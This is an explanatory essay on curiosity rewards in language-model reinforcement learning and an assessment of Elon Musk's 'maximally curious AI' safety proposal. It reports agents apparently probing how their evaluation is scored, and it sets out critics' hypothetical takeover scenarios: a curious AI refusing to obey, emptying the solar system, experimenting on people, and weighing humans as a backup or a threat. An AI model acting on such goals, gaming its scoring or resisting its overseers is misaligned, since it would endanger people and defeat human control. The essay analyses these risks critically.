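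Trainers usually watch for this narrowing by tracking the entropy of the next token, which is 1 bit when the model chooses evenly between two tokens and 0.08 bits when the odds are 99 to 1. A sharp fall in entropy during training is called *entropy collapse*. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the model's answers then lack diversity, which limits further exploration. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing the winning answers concentrates the probabilities, and the model then tries fewer alternatives. In one run of a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

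Low entropy is a warning sign, but a designer can't judge a model by its entropy alone. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that early entropy collapse generally went with worse test results, and that a stronger entropy bonus was better at preventing collapse and improved performance. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the link between entropy and performance depended heavily on the task.

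Forcing entropy up is also a crude way to explore. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher sampling *temperature*, which evens out the token probabilities, delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. An entropy bonus treats all the tokens the model might have drawn at a given point alike, including a confident mistake. Curiosity bonuses are instead meant to single out particular answers worth encouraging.

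### Rewarding surprising answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration), first tried counting. They turned each answer into a short code and counted how often each code came up, but most answers landed on the same or neighbouring codes. They then used the model's own surprise at what it had written:

B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(o_t)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and π(o_t) is the probability the model gave to token t before writing it. This is the logarithm of the answer's *perplexity*. The total reward is

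r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the task reward, α scales the bonus, κ caps it at a fraction of the task reward, and ω is a weight that falls during training. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, κ is 4 and ω is 1, then surprise can raise a correct answer to at most 1.25 and a wrong one to at most −0.75. Among correct answers, the surprising ones gain most. Among wrong answers, the ones the model was confident about lose most.

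Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on four sets of maths problems. Its average score was 48.2% with plain GRPO and 50.6% with the bonus. The bonus added 2.5 percentage points on both the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a US maths competition. That is less than one extra question on a 30-question paper.

The gain also depended on how the weight ω changed over time. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. A gradual linear decline gave 48.7%, and a high weight that dropped abruptly gave 50.6%. Dai and colleagues compared these schedules on the same four tests they used for the main result, so some of the gain may come from choosing the schedule after seeing the scores.

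Their other bonus measures disagreement between predictions of the reward. Some training algorithms use a *critic*, a network that predicts the reward from a partly written answer. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads, trained each on a different random sample of the answers, and used the standard deviation of their predictions as the bonus. With 16 heads, the average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, and four heads did almost as well. The disagreement fell during training and was greater on unfamiliar test questions than on the training set, as expected of a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

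The perplexity bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones throughout training. In ordinary training, this difference existed early on but gradually disappeared, which Dai and colleagues call *calibration collapse*. People who rely on a model's confidence to decide which answers to check might value keeping that difference more than two points of accuracy.

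### Rewarding unfamiliar answers

Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty inside the model. As a language model reads or writes, it represents the text so far as a long vector of numbers, its *hidden state*. Their method, RepExp, averages these vectors over an answer to get a single vector h. It then gives the answer a bonus of

b = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ

where the sum runs over the answers in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Suppose seven of eight answers have the same vector, the eighth points in a perpendicular direction, all have length 1, and λ is 0.1. Each of the seven gets 1/7.1, or 0.14, and the eighth gets 1/1.1, or 0.91. The bonus therefore works like a visit count, except that similar answers share a count.

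Tuyls and colleagues tested RepExp on Qwen-2.5-7b-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus did as well in 80 attempts as the model trained with plain GRPO did in 256. Across their three benchmarks, the bonus reduced the number of attempts needed by a factor of 3.2 to 13.4. It prevented the loss at large k, but sometimes made performance slightly worse at low k. The bonus is therefore most useful when someone can easily check many answers, and may not help a user who reads only the first.

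RepExp compares an answer only with others in the same training batch. An approach the model has tried many times in earlier batches can earn the full bonus again, so this reward encourages variety within a batch more than finding new approaches over the course of training.

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, adapted random network distillation (RND), whose predictor keeps learning throughout training. Applying RND after every token badly harmed performance. One reason is that short openings dominate the predictor's training data, since only long answers reach the later token positions. Their method, IMAGINE, therefore scores each complete answer once. The bonus is the predictor's error on the question and answer together, divided by a running standard deviation of that error.

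Only wrong answers receive this bonus, and the algorithm adds it to the advantage after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. The order matters. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, and one has a bonus of 0.2 while the others have 0.1. If the bonus is added before the division, the first answer gets an advantage of 2.6 and the others get −0.4, the same as if the first were the only correct answer. By this arithmetic, the cap in CDE doesn't limit the influence of surprise on questions that the model always gets wrong.

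With IMAGINE, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 47.4% on Countdown-4, where the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. On GSM8K, a set of easier school maths problems, accuracy rose only from 80.8% to 82.5%. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bonus helps most on hard problems, where ordinary rewards are rare.

They also report an improvement on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36.7%, or from 9 questions to 11. Both models solved as many questions in one attempt as in eight, and each solved only one more in 32. Extra attempts therefore helped both models equally, so this result isn't evidence that the exploration bonus made answers more varied.

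These are small models by the standards of 2026. Tuyls and colleagues found that stronger models benefited more when RepExp selected answers from a pool, while the weakest sometimes did worse than with random selection. This is some reason to expect gains in larger models, but training one with the bonus would be a better test.

### Text as a noisy TV

A language model can generate its own noise, whereas a game agent has to find a television before static can distract it. A model rewarded only for the perplexity of its output would do best by making every token equally likely, because the average of −log π over the tokens it draws is the entropy of its next token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, it would receive about 17 bits of reward per token for writing gibberish.

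Measuring novelty in the hidden states doesn't solve this. When Tuyls and colleagues used RepExp to pick answers from a pool sampled at a high temperature, it lost its advantage over random picking. They suspect that incoherent answers score as novel but are seldom correct.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards only correct answers. It measures surprise with a frozen copy of the model, averaged over the 100 most surprising tokens. It compares each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same question, so an unusual solution earns slightly more reward and a routine one slightly less. The frozen copy continues to score a new style as surprising, but the style gives no advantage once every correct answer shares it.

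| Bonus | Which answers earn it | Limit on its size |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (CDE) | All | A fraction of the task reward, with a falling weight |
| Novel hidden states (RepExp) | All | Between 0 and 1 before weighting |
| RND on whole answers (IMAGINE) | Wrong ones | Shrinks as similar answers become familiar |
| Surprise to a frozen copy | Correct ones | Two standard deviations from the average for correct answers |

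*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty so that a few extremely unlikely tokens can't dominate the reward. A designer can't restrict the bonus to correct answers on tasks where no program can check the answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses the RepExp bonus on such tasks with a weight of 0.1.

None of these protections is complete. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, a wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.6, so an IMAGINE bonus above 0.6 would make it more likely. Restricting the bonus to correct answers is safer, but checking only the final result doesn't show whether the unusual part of a solution helped produce it. A hundred unusual words in an otherwise routine solution could earn the frozen-copy bonus. A designer can test for this by deleting the most surprising passages and seeing whether the model still reaches the same result.

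### What these bonuses leave out

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to calling such bonuses curiosity at all. The bonus in CDE, they argue, measures whether the model's output varies and not whether the model is learning about its environment. They propose four conditions for a curious agent, each with a test that doesn't require looking inside the system:

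1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to an action. The tester scores the prediction against what happens.
2. It improves these predictions from what it observes during the task. Its errors on new cases should fall more than those of an agent that didn't see the observations.
3. It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn. Between two actions of similar value for the task, it should prefer the more informative one, and the preference should disappear when the tester switches off the curiosity signal.
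4. It keeps what it has learned. Its accuracy should survive clearing the text in front of the model, but not clearing its stored memory as well.

For an open-ended agent they add a fifth condition, that it chooses what to investigate.

The objection is valid for the perplexity bonus. In a game, new frames come from the environment, but in a maths problem the model writes everything except the checker's verdict. The objection applies less well to disagreement between the critic's heads, because the heads predict that verdict. The fourth condition is also debatable, because an agent that spends an hour tracking down a fault has sought information even if it then forgets everything.

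Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM, a 2025 system, as meeting all four conditions. It keeps written hypotheses about how a text environment responds and chooses actions according to how much information they are likely to provide. Prediction error worked best as its reward. Learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate.

A simpler signal also comes from the environment. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty whenever an action returns an observation the agent has already seen. The agent can avoid a penalty but never earn a bonus, so noise gives it no reason to abandon its task. But the method compares observations as exact text, so a page with a clock would count as new at every visit.

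### Whether agents ask, look and stop

An agent may need information to do its task even without a curiosity reward. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would find them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, which involves everyday jobs such as managing email, agents read that a command "returns the complete solution to this task" in over 90% of runs but used the command in under 7%.

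On Terminal-Bench, one model used the planted solutions in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. A model trained narrowly, on AppWorld's own tasks, solved 44.2% of them at the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for a model trained on more varied tasks. Over ten attempts, however, the narrowly trained model solved 65.8% and the other 69.0%. The narrowly trained model also used the planted solutions less often. An agent might leave an answer key alone because using it looks like cheating, and counting how many agents opened the file can't distinguish that from a lack of interest.

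Tests in which models ask questions avoid this ambiguity. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand and Pepe, 2025), models played a version of Battleship in which a captain can ask a partner about the board before firing. Many models asked less informative questions than the 42 human players did. Methods for choosing better questions raised the models' expected information gain by up to 0.227 bits per question. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models to imitate a Bayesian agent that always asks the most informative question, but the skill didn't carry over to a kind of task left out of training.

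Agents may also fail to ask at all. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with meaningless text and let models either act or ask what the task was. Some models acknowledged that the information was missing but acted anyway.

Knowing when to stop seeking information is a separate skill. *CaRT* (2025) treats it as a choice at each step between gathering more information and giving a final answer. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents rarely used their own judgements of the evidence to decide when to stop, and kept querying sources they had judged useless. Telling them they could answer without evidence made one model, Qwen3-8B, stop too early. In tests where a source would have started working after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before receiving any real result. A fixed stopping rule imposed from outside led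 to more correct answers than any of the models gave when deciding for themselves.

Most of these tests used models that are now outdated, but *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on forecasting the results of language-model training runs. The models worked either from a prompt alone or as agents that could open files and run code. Running them as agents cost 2 to 18 times as much and changed their skill score by at most 0.11. In a small pilot, giving the models the records of related runs cut their errors by 24% and 44%. More investigation seems to help little when the agent isn't looking where the useful evidence is.

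### Information as a means to a score

An agent can work hard to find something out without being rewarded for curiosity. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on a July incident at OpenAI, METR judged that the agents involved seemed to be driven mainly by wanting to understand how their evaluation was scored. An agent that knows how its score is calculated has a better chance of raising it, so this does not show a curiosity drive.

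To separate the two motives, an experiment has to include a point where the information stops being useful, as it did for the slot-machine player when the odds changed too quickly. An agent trained with a curiosity reward should keep seeking information even then, and score lower on the task as a result.

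## Assessing the proposal for a maximally curious AI

Elon Musk has proposed deliberately giving a superintelligent AI a strong drive to gather information, as a way to keep people safe. Most designers would count an agent as a failure if it followed such a drive at the expense of its task. Musk made the proposal in 2023, the year he founded xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, and he was still defending it in October 2026.

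### Musk's argument

Musk gave an early version of this proposal in April 2023. According to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he said an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans because they are an interesting part of it. Hypebeast's *Elon Musk Announces Plans to Launch "TruthGPT"* quotes his comparison with chimpanzees, which people could hunt to extinction but haven't.

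When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and would seek the truth. He argued that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*). He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and because the AI might end up with the reverse of it (NBC San Diego, *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*).

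Musk gave a fuller version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI can understand the universe only if it exists and is curious, so it has a reason to make intelligence more widespread, varied and long-lasting. It would also want to know what becomes of humanity, which it can't observe if it has wiped humanity out. Eliminating people would destroy information the AI couldn't get anywhere else, and would free only enough resources for a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, much like those it already had.

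This is a better argument than the comparison with other planets because it compares what the AI would gain with what it would lose. Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect sunlight throughout the solar system would lose very little by leaving the planet alone. An AI that still depended on Earth for energy and materials would lose much more, so the argument is less reassuring about the years before AI spreads into space.

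Musk told Patel it would be foolish to expect to control something vastly more intelligent than humans, and he described his conclusions as probabilities. In July 2025, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said he would want to be alive to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

In October 2026, Elon Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that truth-seeking and curiosity were the most important principles for aligning an AI with human interests. In *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited translation on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), he expects a superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them.

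### A mission or a training objective

At its launch, xAI described curiosity as an aim. Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"* quotes the goal xAI gave on its website, which was to understand the true nature of the universe. *Elon Musk Announces xAI* reproduces a summary posted on Twitter, in which xAI repeated Musk's claim that a curious, truth-seeking AI is the safest kind. xAI did not mention a curiosity reward, or any other number for training to maximise, in either statement.

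Patel asked Musk how xAI would keep Grok truth-seeking and stop a model from cheating on its training tasks. Musk said the model's basic assumptions should be as close to true as possible and shouldn't contradict each other. He wants debuggers that can trace a mistake to its origin, down to single neurons if necessary, and expects future training to test a model's designs against the laws of physics. These methods could make an AI more accurate, but none of them rewards it for seeking information. An AI that designed a working rocket engine would earn the same reward whether or not it was curious. Technical documentation from xAI would be better evidence that it trains for curiosity than a mission statement or an interview.

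Truth-seeking and curiosity can also conflict. In a machine transcript on Readwise of the July 2023 launch discussion, Musk describes truth-seeking as trying to minimise the error between what you think is true and what is actually true. If this were used as a reward, Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker would score well by watching a blank screen, which it can predict perfectly. Musk was describing an aspiration, not a formula, but an AI can reduce its errors by observing less as well as by learning more.

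### Making curiosity the ruling goal

The conclusion that a maximally curious AI would be safe depends on four premises: developers can make curiosity its overriding goal, it would find humans highly interesting, it would preserve what interests it, and the people it preserved would live well. If each premise were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold would be about 41%.

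Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes the first premise in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. In his example, developers reward an AI whenever its behaviour looks curious, and it goes on to uncover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune's moons. But it may have learned to value knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, so that no atoms remained whose positions it didn't know.

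Alexander accepts that this problem is no worse for xAI than for anyone else, but thinks curiosity makes it harder to solve in practice. Developers can test whether an AI follows orders while it does office work, long before it is dangerous, and may later be able to order it to help with alignment research. They can also tell an obedient AI to stop, or order it to be curious and change their minds if that goes badly. An AI that began as maximally curious would have no reason to obey.

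Musk replies to such doubts that trying is better than not trying. But Alexander is comparing curiosity with obedience, and Musk's reply only supports choosing curiosity over giving the AI no goal at all. Musk's worry about reversed morality doesn't favour curiosity either. Alexander sees little evidence that training an AI towards a value tends to produce its opposite, and he points out that if it did, training for curiosity could produce an AI that preferred moon dust to cities.

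Patel also objected that rigour about physics doesn't guarantee good values, since scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries. Musk answered that those scientists couldn't escape the systems they were in. This may excuse some of them, but it doesn't answer the objection, because their search for truth still served those governments. Zvi Mowshowitz comments in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that such governments were largely content for physicists to care about whether the rockets went up and not about where they came down.

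xAI has also had trouble controlling Grok's behaviour. In July 2025, Hetzner reports, the chatbot attacked Jews in its posts and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed most of the offensive posts. Mowshowitz reports that the company's former safety team has since left, and that Musk responded by saying safety was everyone's job there. Neither report is about curiosity, but a company that wanted to make curiosity an AI's ruling goal would need a reliable way to check whether it had succeeded.

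### Whether people are interesting enough

Musk says that people are more interesting than rocks. Patel asked whether they are also more interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a maximising AI would compare humanity with every possible alternative, and barren planets are among the less interesting ones.

Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity, and that many copies of the same robot would add little. But as Mowshowitz notes, an AI that valued variety could make its robots different from each other. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying people, an AI might find intelligent lizards more interesting. It might also decide that the most complex thing about people is how their fingerprints form, and so it might grow a trillion fingers in vats.

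A better reply is that humanity doesn't have to be the most interesting thing to study for the AI to have a reason to keep it. An AI with ample resources could study many things at once, and would have a reason to keep anything that taught it more than the same resources would teach it if used elsewhere. The only known civilisation would probably teach it more than the thousandth new type of robot.

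But the AI would also learn less from each additional person it studied. A random sample of 10,000 people is typically enough to estimate the average of a trait to within about 1% of its standard deviation. The AI might need more people than that to learn how cities or economies work, but this reply still gives it a much stronger reason to keep some humans than to keep eight billion.

### From interest to preservation

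Alexander's shortest objection is that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. He suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and study the rest in simulations. If it sought only general principles, the simulated people could be as crude as the citizens in a city-building game. Dazed (2023) similarly objects that people are very curious about nature but have still destroyed rainforests and driven species to extinction.

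A scientist can breed more fruit flies, but an AI that destroyed humanity might never get it back. As long as the AI didn't know what else it might want to learn from people, it would have a reason to put off destroying them. This is a serious reply to the fruit-fly objection, but it fails if the AI can store enough detail to recreate people whenever it has a new question, because it could then destroy them without losing the information.

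Mowshowitz also argues that an AI could make the universe easier to understand. It could answer Musk's question about where humanity will go by making sure that humanity goes nowhere. Whether the AI would have an incentive to do this depends on its reward. Suppose 100 closed rooms each contain a card that is equally likely to be red or green. The AI can look at every card, or it can paint them all red. Either way it ends up certain of their colours, so a reward for having little uncertainty left makes the two options equally good. A reward for information gain favours looking, which gains 100 bits, over painting, which gains none. Mowshowitz's objection and Alexander's empty solar system are therefore problems for the first reward but not the second.

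The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't help the argument much. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that Musk has used it as a warning, saying that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed those primates into very small habitats. People also protect chimpanzees out of sympathy and a sense of duty, so the reserves don't show that curiosity alone would be enough.

According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), Musk suggested in December 2026 that humans could serve as a safeguard if digital intelligence turned out to be fragile. This reason for keeping people doesn't require them to be interesting. An AI has to survive to keep learning, so it might well want a backup. But the reason would last only until the AI could build a better backup, and the same interest in survival could make it treat people as a threat.

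### From preservation to welfare

Even if the AI kept people alive, it might not treat them well. Alexander suggests that it could find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Shin brings up a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer kills all but five people and tortures the survivors. The computer preserves those people and seems to find them interesting, though a story isn't evidence of what an AI would do.

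One could reply that an AI that wants to see how humanity develops should interfere as little as possible, as in Musk's nature reserve. This would rule out torture and control groups, but also help such as preventing a war or curing a disease, because that changes what happens next.

KL-KSA, the ideal agent that maximises information gain, provably learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. If it could act in ways that help or harm people, it would have to learn how they respond to both. It might be able to work this out from history or general principles, but if those and observation weren't enough, it would have a reason to experiment on people.

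When Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best people could hope for, Musk said that an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would emphasise this to Grok. But the AI would then value human civilisation for a reason other than curiosity.

### Curiosity as one value among several

Alexander says that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole alignment strategy. Musk has more recently mentioned other values too. In the December 2026 interview, he said he wanted to give AI American values such as freedom of action and thought, according to Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026). In a Chinese translation of the same interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he suggests that an AI could aim to maximise the total freedom of action of all humans.

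This does much more for people's welfare than curiosity does, since someone in a tank or a control group has little freedom of action. But total freedom can still rise when a minority loses its freedom. Musk also acknowledged that these values aren't shared worldwide, so he is again choosing whose values to use. His 2023 proposal was meant to avoid that choice.

An AI with both goals also needs a rule for when they conflict. If it earns 1 point per bit of information and loses 1,000 points for imprisoning someone, it will imprison a person to learn 1,001 bits. Developers could instead allow the AI to pursue knowledge only in ways that don't reduce anyone's freedom. This is the most defensible version of the proposal, but its safety comes from the constraint. Developers would have to specify and instil that constraint as reliably as any other value.

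### What "interesting" means under each reward

Musk's argument relies on an everyday sense of "interesting", but the formal rewards define it in different ways. The table lists the inferred consequences of each definition for people. The inferences come from simple or idealised models, and a real superintelligence might not resemble any of them.

| Reward | When people would be interesting | What could be more interesting |
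|---|---|---|
| Surprise or prediction error | As long as the AI can't predict them | Random noise |
| Visit counts or random network distillation | While they look or behave unlike anything it has seen | A large supply of unfamiliar images |
| Information gain | While observing them helps it choose between hypotheses | Anything that teaches it more for the same effort |
| Learning progress | While its predictions about them are improving | A subject it is learning faster |
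| Compression progress | While they reveal patterns that shorten its record of the past | An artificial puzzle with the solution attached |

Alexander suspects that under most formal definitions of curiosity, something people would find very boring would score higher than anything they find interesting. Noise and artificial puzzles are examples. His own example is an AI that replaces people with random noise because noise is more complex. This could happen with a reward for surprise, but not with one for information gain.

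Information gain suits Musk's argument better than surprise does, but an AI can run out of information to gain from humanity. Suppose that an AI learns 100 bits from studying humanity in the first year and that this amount halves each year, while it could always learn 1 bit a year by using the same resources elsewhere. It would learn about 1.6 bits from people in the seventh year but only 0.8 in the eighth, so an ideal maximiser would then move the resources.

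Under this reward, people are worth studying only while they are unpredictable in ways the AI can learn from. It would learn nothing from someone whose every action it could predict, or whose remaining unpredictability was pure chance. This too is an inference from idealised agents. A real AI might never run out of things to learn about people, because they have children, invent things and react to the AI itself.

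How long people stayed interesting to the AI would also depend on what it was trying to learn. It could eventually finish learning the general laws of human behaviour, but it could keep finding out what people were doing for as long as they kept changing. Once it had nothing more to learn from them, information gain would give it no reason to harm them for the sake of harming them, but also no reason to leave them any resources it could use to learn about something else.
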